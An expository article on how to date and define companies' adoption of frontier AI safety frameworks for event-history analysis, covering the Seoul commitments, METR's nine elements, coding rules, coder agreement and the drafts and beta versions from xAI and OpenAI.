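# Dating the adoption of frontier AI safety frameworks for event-history analysis

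## Safety frameworks and event-history data

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for identifying, evaluating and mitigating severe risks from its most capable models. The usual concerns are that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, automate serious cyberattacks, or take over AI research. In a typical framework, the company names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, explains how it will test for them, and commits to security measures and limits on release if the tests find them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, counted twelve companies with a published framework in December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*,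 2025).

Event-history analysis is a family of statistical methods for studying whether and when something happens to members of a population. Researchers have used it to study deaths, bankruptcies, job changes and, in political science, the spread of laws from one state to another. It could help explain why some developers published safety frameworks early while others waited or never published one. For each company, the researcher needs the date it adopted a framework, or a record that it has not yet done so, and the period during which it could have adopted one. Both are harder to determine than they seem, partly because of how the frameworks came about.

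### Where the frameworks came from

The concept is METR's, from the time when the organisation still called itself ARC Evals. In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), dated 26 September 2023, a responsible scaling policy is one in which a developer specifies what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to go on deploying or scaling up. METR wanted five components in a good policy:

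- limits, meaning the specific observations that would show further scaling to be unsafe;
- protections, the measures needed to contain catastrophic risks;
- evaluation, the procedures for catching early warning signs;
- response, including readiness to pause if protections could not improve fast enough;
- accountability, so that outsiders could check whether the developer kept to the policy.

A developer might, for example, commit to test whether its models could help someone make bioweapons, and to build no more models with strong abilities of that kind until it could protect their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft. METR presented such policies as a voluntary first step and expected voluntary commitments alone to be insufficient. It thought more than one developer could realistically draft and adopt a reasonably strong first version within a few months.

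Anthropic (2023) had already announced its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September, a week before the date on METR's page, and credited ARC Evals with originating the broader approach. The two organisations had worked together on it, so the order of the dates is unsurprising. But if the observation period starts on the day METR explained the concept, the first adoption falls outside it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks next. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), these three were the only companies with detailed policies among the sixteen that then made a joint promise in Seoul.

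### The Seoul commitments

That promise was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists the sixteen original signatories. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. All sixteen promised to show how they had met the commitments by publishing "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025.

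The companies also commit to setting thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explaining how their mitigations will keep risks below those thresholds. They agree to describe what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and in the extreme case they promise not to develop or deploy the model. The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", which the signatories define as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Companies may withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society.

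*Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the UK government's press release for the occasion, qualifies the duty to publish a framework with the words "where they have not done so already". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published their first frameworks, so the deadline mattered only for the other thirteen companies.

The second detail is that four companies were added to the list of signatories later. The page history of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows additions on 7 February 2025, and MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported the same day that the new signatories were Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. If the four joined that day, they had only a few days before the deadline, the Paris summit the following week, while the original sixteen had almost nine months.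 But the page history only shows when the web page changed, and the companies may well have agreed earlier. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a public list, tracks which signatories have since published frameworks.

### Hazard, survival and censoring

Averaging the waiting times of only the companies that have a safety framework underestimates how long developers take to adopt one, because it leaves out the slow companies that have not yet published theirs. Assigning those companies the last day of the study as an adoption date is also wrong, because it records adoptions that did not happen.

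Event-history analysis avoids both errors by cutting time into periods, here months, and treating each month as a separate occasion on which a company may or may not adopt. The risk set in a given month consists of the companies that could adopt then and have not yet done so. A company leaves it after adopting. The hazard is the probability that a company in the risk set adopts during that month. If T is the month of adoption, then

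h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

where the vertical bar means "given that". The condition does a lot of work: h(20) is the chance of adopting in month 20 for a company that has gone nineteen months without a framework, which may be very different from the chance, seen from the start, that a company will adopt in exactly that month.

The survival function S(t) is the probability that a company still has no framework at the end of month t. (The vocabulary comes from medicine, so a "survivor" here is a company that has not adopted.) To get that far, the company must pass through every month without adopting, and the probabilities multiply:

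S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

Both formulas are standard, and *Mechanisms and mediation in survival analysis* gives them in this form. With a constant hazard of 5% a month, for example, S(12) is 0.95 to the twelfth power, or about 0.54, so slightly more than half of the companies would still have no framework after a year.

A company is right-censored when observation of it ends before it has adopted a framework. Its adoption time, T, is then known only to be later than the last month observed, C. The researcher records the smaller of T and C, as in *Simultaneous Estimation and Model Choice for Big Discrete Time-to-Event Data* (2025), and marks which of the two it was. The company still provides evidence of slow adoption for every month up to C. This treatment is fair only if observation stops for reasons unrelated to how close the company was to adopting, as it does when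 the whole dataset has a fixed closing date.

This information goes into a table with one row per company per month. The three companies below are invented, and the data end after month 6.

| Company | Month | Companies that adopted earlier | Adopts this month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alder | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Alder | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Birch | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Birch | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Birch | 3 | 0 | 0 |
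| Birch | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Birch | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Birch | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Cedar | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Cedar | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Alder adopts a framework in month 3 and has no rows after that. Birch does not adopt one during the observation period, so it is right-censored and has six zeros. Cedar is a case of delayed entry because it starts developing frontier models in month 4, and it adopts a framework in month 5.

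The estimated hazard is the number of adoptions in a month divided by the size of the risk set. In month 3 the risk set contains Alder and Birch, one of them adopts, and the hazard is 1/2. In month 5 it contains Birch and Cedar, and the hazard is again 1/2. In the other months it is zero. Survival therefore drops from 1 to 1/2 in month 3 and to 1/4 in month 5. If the researcher had kept the same adoption dates but treated Cedar as able to adopt from month 1, and so given it rows from that month, the risk set in month 3 would have had three members. The hazard that month would have been 1/3, and survival would have ended at 1/3 instead of 1/4.

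To see what affects the hazard, the researcher fits a regression for yes-or-no outcomes, such as a logit or probit model, with the last column as the outcome and the company's characteristics as predictors. These characteristics may change from month to month, as the third column does. One company can supply several rows because each row concerns a probability conditional on having reached that period, so the rows need only be independent in that conditional sense. Alder's three rows jointly have the probability (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × h(3), and Birch's six have the probability S(6). *The Role of Time, Weather and Google Trends* (2020) justifies using several rows per person in the same way when it applies this layout to the days on which people answer web surveys. The extra rows do not add adoptions, however, so the table has eleven rows but only two events, and a coder who accepted a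 borderline document from Birch in month 6 would raise the number of events to three.

### The lottery study

*State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations* (Berry and Berry, 1990) introduced political scientists to event-history analysis, and later work on policy diffusion grew out of it. The article examined why American states set up lotteries when they did. Earlier scholars had mostly kept explanations based on a state's own politics and economy separate from those based on imitation of its neighbours. To test the first kind, they usually related the year of adoption, or whether a state had adopted by some cut-off date, to state characteristics measured at a single point in time. Because adoptions were spread over decades, this could mean explaining a recent law by the state's income a generation earlier. It also left no way to test whether states adopt popular policies in election years.

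Berry and Berry used state-years instead. Their data cover the 48 continental states from 1964, when New Hampshire adopted the first lottery, to 1986, with one row for every year that a state began without a lottery. In principle a state becomes at risk once some state has seriously considered the policy, but nobody can date that reliably, so by convention they started with the first adoption. By their list of adoption years, 27 states had a lottery by the end of 1986 and 21 did not. The 21 contribute 23 rows each and the adopters contribute 418 altogether, for a total of 901 state-years. About 3% of these include an adoption.

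Their model was a probit, which converts a weighted sum of the predictors into a probability using the cumulative normal distribution. The estimates below come from the version with all seven variables. It covers 857 state-years and excludes the years when Minnesota and Nebraska had non-partisan legislatures, because party control is undefined for them.

| Variable | Expected sign | Estimate | t-ratio |
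|---|---|---|---|
| Year of an election for governor | + | 0.82 | 2.34 |
| Neither an election year nor the year after one | + | 0.59 | 1.71 |
| Real income per head, previous year | + | 0.023 | 3.34 |
| Budget surplus relative to spending, previous year | − | −1.69 | −1.30 |
| One party controls governorship and legislature | + | −0.40 | −1.83 |
| Share of population in fundamentalist religions | − | −0.034 | −2.11 |
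| Bordering states that already have a lottery | + | 0.27 | 2.86 |

The neighbour effect made the article influential. It also has a plausible mechanism, since people near a border can drive across it to buy tickets and spend their money in the other state. The equation includes the state's own characteristics, which makes it less likely that similarity between neighbours is mistaken for imitation, at least where the similarity is in something measured. Other results are weaker than the article's summary suggests. Berry and Berry count the budget hypothesis as confirmed, but its t-ratio of −1.30 is smaller in magnitude than the roughly 1.65 that their one-tailed test requires at the 5% level. Party control had the opposite sign to the one they predicted, which they explained after the fact by arguing that a united government can pass a real tax increase and has less need of a lottery.

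Berry and Berry also converted the estimates into yearly probabilities, using a version without party control. For a state with average income and religious make-up and middling finances, the predicted chance of adopting a lottery in an election year is 1.3% if no neighbour has one, 4.2% if two do and 23.4% if six do. In the year after an election, going from no such neighbours to six raises the chance only from 0.1% to 6.5%. They took this as evidence that neighbours matter more when politicians already have a motive to act. That reading seems too generous, because the equation has no term for such an interaction and each neighbour adds the same 0.25 to the weighted sum in every year. The gap arises because the cumulative normal curve is nearly flat where the probability is close to zero and steeper further up, so much of the pattern comes from the choice of model.

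### Why a lottery law is easier to date

Berry and Berry could date their 27 events in one paragraph of an appendix. A state creates a lottery by a legal act that leaves a public record, and the act is much the same in every state. All forty-eight states existed throughout the period. Over 23 years, the calendar year is precise enough, so a few weeks' doubt about a date rarely matters.

A company policy has none of these advantages. The developer decides what to call the document, what to put in it and when to release it. Internal approval, publication and entry into force can fall on three different days. Anthropic's case is about as clear as any, since it published Version 1.0 on the policy's stated effective date, 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023), but the board must have formally approved the policy before the announcement, which mentions that approval. Companies are also founded, or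 begin to build frontier models, partway through the period. Only 27 months separate the first framework from METR's count of twelve, so an error of one month can change the order in which companies appear to have adopted frameworks.

Legislative terms fit company commitments poorly. AGORA, whose categories suit bills and statutes, lists the Seoul commitments as "proposed" and "not yet enacted", although the sixteen companies had already agreed to them and no enactment was needed.

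## What counts as a framework

METR's list of twelve frameworks includes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to specific levels of model capability, and Cohere's Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, which is mainly about secure products for business customers. METR leaves out documents from IBM and Samsung, although both companies signed the Seoul commitments and published something they called a framework. Anyone who counts adoptions needs a written rule that explains METR's choices or replaces them.

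A rule for what counts as a framework can go by what the company calls the document or claims for it, by whether the document does what the Seoul commitments asked for, or by which elements it contains. The number of adopters is fourteen if IBM and Samsung count, twelve on METR's list, nine if a framework must have capability thresholds, and six if it must have all nine elements that METR looked for in December 2025.

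### Two definitions

METR defines frontier safety policies as protocols that leading AI companies adopt to ensure that the risks of developing and deploying state-of-the-art models stay at an acceptable level. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives almost the same definition, but describes risk management policies that outline how companies "intend to keep" those risks acceptable. This wording is easier to apply, because a coder can see from a document what a company intends, but not whether the policy will keep risks acceptable. METR's word "leading" would also exclude a small developer that published exactly the same text as Anthropic. It is better to use a separate rule to decide which companies belong in the study.

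Neither definition excludes much. Both depend on an "acceptable" level of risk, and Alaga and colleagues observe that each developer decides for itself what that is. They say that frameworks mainly address catastrophic risks, by which they mean 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, but they allow for other unacceptable risks too. They also describe four components that frameworks typically have:

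- risk identification, including the level at which a threat would become unacceptable;
- risk assessment, usually by testing models for dangerous capabilities;
- risk mitigation, including "red lines" at which the developer must pause;
- risk governance, meaning the procedures that keep the company to its own policy.

These are descriptions of existing frameworks, not requirements for counting as one, since the same passage says that frameworks could in principle vary a great deal. Using this definition, Alaga and colleagues counted four published frameworks in 2024, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic. The first edition of METR's *Common Elements*, from August 2024, analysed only the first three.

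The rubric is for grading frameworks from A to F, using seven criteria and 21 indicators. One indicator is whether there is a clear causal path from the company's measures to lower risk. A framework that got an F on every criterion would still count as one. A study of when companies adopted frameworks should record quality as a separate variable, because otherwise an early but weak policy will look like no policy.

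### The company's own label

A document's title is a poor guide to whether it counts as a framework. Only four of the twelve documents on METR's list have "safety framework" in their titles (those of Google DeepMind, Naver, G42 and Amazon). Samsung's does too, but it isn't on the list. Anthropic and Magic call their documents policies, and Nvidia calls its document a risk assessment.

The company's own account of what it has done is more informative. In *Trustworthy AI at scale*, a newsroom post of 7 February 2025, IBM says that it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul and describes how its AI governance "aligns with" their core objectives. Samsung's *AI Ethics* web page says the company announced its AI Safety Framework to fulfil the "Seoul AI Business Pledge", which is separate from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, though Samsung signed both. A coder who accepts any company's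 claim to have published a safety framework would add IBM and Samsung to METR's twelve adopters, for a total of fourteen. One who accepts only claims about the Frontier AI Safety Commitments would add just IBM, for a total of thirteen.

METR has described the IBM and Samsung documents inconsistently. It wrote in a footnote to its March 2025 edition of *Common Elements* that the two companies had published "similar documents" in response to the Seoul commitments. It later wrote on its list that IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI, meaning models that run on the product itself.

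A company's claim to have a framework usually comes with a date, and two coders will rarely disagree about whether the company made it. Going by the claim may be the right rule for a study of why companies want to be seen as responsible. But it counts a company as an adopter just for announcing a framework, which is a serious drawback if the study is about how companies manage risk.

### Whether it answers the Seoul commitments

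In Seoul, companies promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks". Of the eight numbered paragraphs in AGORA's copy of the commitments, II, on thresholds for intolerable risk, and IV, on what happens if a model reaches one, are the most useful to a coder for distinguishing a frontier safety framework from other documents. Other paragraphs cover accountability and transparency, which many ordinary corporate AI policies also address.

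IBM's post fails on both. IBM refers to its ethics principles, its data management and a guide to responsible use of its Granite models, then lists open-source projects and partnerships it supports. It names no severe risk, no threshold and no circumstance in which it would withhold a model.

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* comes closer. The five-page document describes a four-phase testing process, from planning to re-assessment, that includes threat modelling and internal red-teaming. If tests reveal a vulnerability, the development team may retrain the model or choose a safer one to deploy. However, the benchmarks cover toxicity, bias, truthfulness and general reliability, and the document sets no threshold for severe risk. The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier models, and the models inside consumer electronics may well not be frontier models. If they aren't, it would be misleading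 to say that Samsung failed to adopt a framework, because it may never have had a frontier model for one to cover.

Cohere's framework is the hardest to classify. When Cohere (2025) announced it on 11 February 2025, it spoke of "real-world risks" and the needs of enterprise customers, and in the document itself it describes an approach to helping enterprises build safe and secure products. The risks METR found in it are malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who rated the twelve frameworks for SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, report that Cohere explicitly declines to cover nuclear and radiological risks and self-replicating models because research on these is still immature. Cohere therefore did consider severe risks and gave reasons for excluding some of them. METR and SaferAI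 both count the document, but a coder who strictly applies the words "focused on severe risks" could reasonably exclude it, leaving eleven adopters.

A rule based on the Seoul text must also cover earlier documents. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, so the policy cannot have been a response to a promise made in May 2024. A document should therefore count if it would satisfy the promise, regardless of when or why the company published it.

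### Counting METR's nine elements

The content test is whether a policy contains particular provisions. METR checks each policy for nine elements and names the companies whose policies have them. The last two columns below give the number of companies, out of twelve, whose policies have each element in the March and December 2025 editions.

| Element | What the policy must contain | March | December |
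|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require new mitigations | 9 | 9 |
| Weight security | Measures against theft of the model's weights | 11 | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Measures against misuse of dangerous capabilities | 11 | 12 |
| Halting deployment | Conditions for not releasing a model | 8 | 9 |
| Halting development | Conditions for stopping work on a model | 7 | 8 |
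| Full elicitation | An intention to test models so that their abilities are not underestimated | 7 | 7 |
| Evaluation timing | When and how often tests take place | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight of the policy | 10 | 12 |
| Updating | An intention to revise the policy periodically | 12 | 12 |

Recounting by company gives a less even picture.

| Company | March | December | Missing in December |
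|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 9 | None |
| OpenAI | 9 | 9 | None |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 9 | None |
| G42 | 9 | 9 | None |
| Microsoft | 9 | 9 | None |
| Meta | 8 | 9 | None |
| Amazon | 8 | 8 | Halting development |
| Magic | 7 | 7 | Halting deployment, elicitation |
| xAI | 5 | 6 | Halting development, elicitation, timing |
| Naver | 5 | 5 | Thresholds, weight security, halting development, elicitation |
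| Nvidia | 3 | 5 | Thresholds, halting deployment, elicitation, timing |
| Cohere | 3 | 4 | Thresholds, both halting conditions, elicitation, timing |

In December, every policy had deployment mitigations, accountability and updating, so requiring any of these does not change the count. Requiring capability thresholds removes Naver, Nvidia and Cohere, leaving nine companies. Requiring all nine elements leaves six companies.

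The same table can be used to approximate a strict reading of the Seoul commitments, which in the extreme case (paragraph IV) involve halting both development and deployment. Six companies have capability thresholds and both halting conditions, and they are the same six that have all nine elements. If one halting condition is enough, Magic, Amazon and xAI also qualify, for a total of nine. The match is only approximate because the Seoul text also allows thresholds based on estimates of risk, safeguards or the context of deployment. Nvidia's risk categories depend on a model's capabilities, intended use and level of autonomy, and its policy has a condition for halting development. A lenient coder might therefore count it as a tenth.

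METR drew up the nine elements in August 2024 from what the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in common, and in March 2025 it checked whether the nine newer policies had them too. A company therefore passes the full test by resembling three early adopters, which builds imitation partly into the definition of adoption. This matters most in a study of diffusion. A company with a serious policy of a different kind would also do badly. For example, METR notes that Magic and xAI rely on quantitative benchmarks much more than most of the others, and neither gets credit for full elicitation.

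Reviewers can disagree about whether a framework contains even one particular element. METR says xAI's August 2025 framework has capability thresholds, and quotes a sentence from it about the "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures that xAI may utilize". Stelling and colleagues write that xAI's draft had specific capability thresholds but the final version removed them. The word "may" could be part of the difficulty, because METR can accept the sentence as describing a threshold, while SaferAI marks such wording down as discretionary. If Stelling and colleagues are right, the count under the thresholds rule is eight.

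The number of elements does not measure a framework's strength either. Magic has seven of the nine elements and a SaferAI score of 11%, while Nvidia has five and scores 16%.

### Which version the table describes

METR's December 2025 table describes the policies in force that month. If a researcher combines it with the dates on which companies first published their policies, some companies will appear to have started with provisions that they added later.

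METR changed seven of its 108 judgements between the March and December editions. It newly credited Meta with evaluation timing, xAI with accountability and a condition for halting deployment, Nvidia with accountability and a condition for halting development, and Cohere with deployment mitigations. It no longer credited xAI with evaluation timing. Under the thresholds rule, the same nine companies qualify in both editions. Under the rule that requires all nine elements, five companies qualify in March and six in December, when Meta is added.

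A revision could plausibly explain Meta's change. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), part of an index that grades AI companies on safety, dates version 1.1 of Meta's framework to 14 July 2025. If that revision added the missing provision, Meta adopted in July under the strictest rule, but before the end of March under all the others. For xAI, METR compared a draft in March with a final version in December.

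The other three changes are harder to explain by revision. METR's list gives a last-updated date for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but not for Nvidia or Cohere. The list is incomplete, since it has no such date for Meta either, but METR may have read the same Nvidia and Cohere documents more generously the second time.

Even the March edition is too late to show what the first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks contained. METR used version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework for that edition, and METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic had replaced its first version in October 2024. The August 2024 edition came before both replacements. METR took the nine elements from what the three policies shared at that time, so Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's first versions presumably had all nine. Coding those texts directly would be safer.

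The December table is also going out of date. METR now lists five later versions of Anthropic's policy, from 3.0 to 3.4. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published and updated fuller frameworks.

### Model cards, pledges and templates

A model card is a document about one model, often with the results of its safety tests. It can contain more about dangerous capabilities than a thin framework does, and SaferAI considered model cards and research papers in an earlier round of ratings. Stelling and colleagues stopped doing this for three reasons. First, a framework commits a company to continuing practice, while a card may only record what the company did once. They give the example of open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for problems nobody specified in advance. Anthropic published a description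 of this practice in 2022, but if its current framework does not mention it, an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic still follows it. Second, companies differ greatly in how much they publish, so counting these documents favours large companies. Third, the cards vary in depth, even between models from the same company.

An adoption event should mark the point at which a company commits to treating future models in a certain way. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a July 2025 report by Chen, Chen and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory, is a risk analysis, so it would not count despite the word "framework" in its title.

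Blog posts should be eligible. Naver published its framework on a technology blog, and METR accepts it. A post that only describes tests the company ran before a release belongs with the model cards, but one that also explains what the company will do when a later model fails such tests can count.

Shanghai AI Laboratory also wrote an actual framework, with the social enterprise Concordia AI, and released it in July 2025. It would do well on content. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes its "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk, with detailed thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. But the two organisations meant it as an example for developers to adopt, so its publication does not count as adoption by any company. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework*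 (2025) is similar. It is written from the point of view of a hypothetical developer and is in the public domain. A real developer that put its name to METR's text and applied it to its own models would be adopting a framework, even if it changed nothing else.

Joint pledges also don't count as frameworks. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed AI safety commitments in December 2024, promising to assess models before release. Zhang and colleagues also mention reports that DeepSeek has tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber abilities without disclosing the results. Neither the pledge nor the reported testing is a company's own published policy. Signing the Seoul commitments doesn't count as adoption either, because if it did, all sixteen original signatories would have adopted by 21 May 2024.

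A reasonable main rule would be to count a document if a developer has published it, it applies to that developer's own future models, it addresses at least one severe risk such as biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of control, and it commits the developer to some response when a model poses that risk. This rule excludes IBM and Samsung, as well as model cards, templates and joint pledges. Of METR's twelve, only Cohere is in serious doubt, and the analysis can be run with and without Cohere.

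### One event or nine

Political scientists faced a version of this problem when they moved from studying lotteries to studying more complicated laws. *Approaches to Modeling the Adoption and Diffusion of Policies with Multiple Components* (Boehmke 2008) gives the example of state policies on pain management, for which a research group recommended eight measures. It is clear whether a state has a lottery, but much less clear how many of the eight measures it must pass to count as having a pain-management policy.

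Boehmke proposes recording each component separately. For frameworks, let Y(i,k,t) be 1 if company i adopts element k in month t, and 0 otherwise. Each element has its own risk set, so a company with capability thresholds but no halting conditions has left the risk set for thresholds but remains in two others. Boehmke describes three ways to analyse such data.

Fitting a separate model for each element allows each to have its own causes. But only seven companies have adopted full elicitation, which leaves little data for its model. And if the three elements that all twelve companies have were in each company's first published framework, the models for those elements would duplicate a model of publication.

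The researcher can estimate one pooled model on the stacked data for all the elements, with a separate baseline hazard for each element if necessary. METR's December coding then gives 89 events instead of 12, but the gain is smaller than it seems because most of a company's elements arrived together in one document and reflect one decision. Boehmke recommends standard errors that allow for such clustering, which here would mean clustering by company. He also warns that a variable may encourage one element and discourage another, so that a single coefficient for both comes out near zero. Commercial pressure could do this, since it gives a company a reason to protect its weights from theft and a reason not to promise to stop development.

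*A combined model.* The event is now the adoption of any element at all:

Y(i,t) = the largest of Y(i,1,t), Y(i,2,t), …, Y(i,9,t)

A company has an event in any month when it adds at least one element, and it stays in the risk set until it has all nine elements. Meta's July 2025 revision would be a second event if it added evaluation timing. This approach covers first adoption and later expansion in one model. However, the equation records only gains, and according to METR's coding, xAI also lost an element.

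Boehmke generally prefers something between separate and pooled models. That suits the American states, which number about fifty and have long legislative records. Twelve companies are involved here, and METR's two editions only show which elements were present at two points in 2025. To date each element, someone would have to code every version of every framework. Until then, a single adoption event under a stated rule is the better outcome variable, and the count of elements is more useful for describing what each company adopted.

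### Agreement between coders

Any rule stricter than the company's own claim requires judgement, and the usual check is double coding. Two people apply the written rule to the same documents without seeing each other's answers, and the researcher compares the results before they discuss them. Simple percentage agreement is too flattering, because two coders who accept nearly everything will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

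κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of documents on which the coders agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each accepted documents at random, at their usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders judge fourteen documents, METR's twelve and those of IBM and Samsung, with these invented results:

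| | Coder B accepts | Coder B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A accepts | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Coder A rejects | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 4 | 14 |

They agree on eleven of the fourteen documents, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 11/14, or 0.79. By chance, both would accept a document with probability 11/14 × 10/14 and both would reject it with probability 3/14 × 4/14, giving an expected agreement of 0.62. Kappa is therefore 0.16/0.38, or about 0.43, much lower than the raw agreement of 79%.

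With so few documents, kappa is also unstable. If coder B had accepted one of the two documents that only coder A accepted, kappa would have been 0.58. If coder A had accepted METR's twelve and coder B had accepted all fourteen, they would have agreed on 86% of the documents, but kappa would have been zero because coder B rejected none. The list of disputed documents is therefore worth publishing along with the statistic.

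Stelling and colleagues had one researcher score three of their four areas and another score the fourth. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This probably improved the scores, but reviewing existing scores is not independent double coding, and they report no agreement statistic. Alaga and colleagues suggest a Delphi study as one method for grading frameworks. Participants grade first, discuss their reasons in a workshop and then revise their grades, so the first-round grades can be used to measure agreement.

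METR's two editions allow a rough test on real documents. Excluding Meta and the four companies with a recorded update leaves seven companies and 63 judgements. METR made the same judgement both times in 60 cases (95%), and kappa is 0.88. These figures probably overstate how well independent coders would agree, since METR had its own earlier table to work from. All three changes are in the two weakest documents, Nvidia's and Cohere's, which each had three elements in March. A rule requiring at least four elements would have classed both companies as non-adopters in March and adopters in December, possibly with no change to their documents.

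## Drafts, beta versions and the date of adoption

OpenAI adopted its framework in December 2023 or in April 2025, depending on whether a beta version counts. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a draft in February 2025 and a final version in August, so its adoption date also depends on whether drafts count. Nvidia never called its document a draft, but the public evidence narrows its first appearance only to a period of about seven weeks.

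The same framework can have as many as eight dates.

| Date | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | When did the company say it would write a framework? | OpenAI, 26 October 2023 |
| Draft | When did it show outsiders a provisional text? | xAI, 10 February 2025 |
| First public text | When could outsiders first read any version? | OpenAI, 18 December 2023 |
| Board approval | When did the company's leaders accept the policy? | Anthropic, by 19 September 2023 |
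| Entry into force | From when did the company say the policy applied? | Nvidia, August 2025 |
| Date printed in the file | When did the company finish this version? | xAI, 20 August 2025 |
| First archived copy | By when was the text certainly public? | The Internet Archive's first capture of a PDF |
| First appearance on a tracker | By when had an outside observer noticed it? | Nvidia, in METR's March 2025 report |

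For a study of diffusion, the date the first public text appeared is usually the best choice, because other companies can hardly imitate a policy before they can read it. For a study of how companies manage risk, the date staff had to start following the policy is more useful, but few companies disclose it. Board approval is even harder to date, as in Anthropic's case.

The date on which a company announces plans for a framework is too early to count as the adoption date. OpenAI (2023) described its work on a preparedness framework in a statement for the UK AI Safety Summit, 53 days before it published the framework. AGORA lists that statement as "enacted" on the day it appeared, so a researcher who copied AGORA's dates without reading the documents could put OpenAI's adoption in October 2023. The dates printed in framework documents tend to be too late, since a company that replaces a file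 usually replaces the date in it too.

### xAI's draft

xAI (2025) released a draft of its Risk Management Framework in the week of the Paris summit, the deadline that the Seoul signatories had accepted. The file name contains the date 10 February 2025. xAI called the text a "first draft iteration", expected it to apply to "future models not currently in development", and planned to release an updated version within three months.

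In the draft, xAI wrote that safeguards would be adequate only if its model, Grok, performed within the "stated thresholds". A table gives a threshold for each benchmark (standard test), but these are placeholders. The entry for a test of practical virology is "X% (e.g. 15%)", next to a note that the best language models had scored 35.4%. xAI said it would set the thresholds for malicious use in a future version and that its plans for loss of control were not yet fully developed.

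A second draft from xAI (2025) has 20 February in its file name. In it, xAI repeated the three-month promise and added that Grok could answer otherwise restricted requests if the information was already easy to find. The deadline was therefore 10 May or 20 May, depending on the draft. On 14 May, Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* that, according to the watchdog group The Midas Project, xAI had missed the earlier deadline. xAI later missed the second deadline too. Çelebi also says that xAI released the draft at the Seoul summit, but the summit had taken place the previous May. News reports are therefore not a safe source of dates either.

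The final version from xAI (2025) gives 20 August 2025 as the date of its last update, 191 days after the first draft. It covers the models xAI already had. It also requires that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on the MASK test, before it is released. The draft had offered the MASK threshold as an example.

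AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls the February text a "(not implemented) draft" and says the biggest change in August was the removal of thresholds for evaluations. The files only partly support this. xAI dropped the placeholder limits on what a model can do but set firm limits on how a model behaves. This may be why METR and SaferAI disagree about whether the August version has capability thresholds.

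The final version is weaker in some places. In February, xAI wrote that if it learned of an imminent catastrophe it "would" notify law enforcement and, if necessary, shut down the system, but in August it wrote only that it "may" do so. Although later files from xAI (2025) and xAI (2026) have a new title, they are revisions and don't affect the date of first adoption.

### OpenAI's beta version

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* is dated 18 December 2023 on its cover. OpenAI described the framework as a living document and its risk thresholds as speculative. OpenAI was still building some of the tests and creating the Safety Advisory Group that would oversee risk assessments. A forum post from the time, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, describes the framework as "not done" and looks forward to the finished version.

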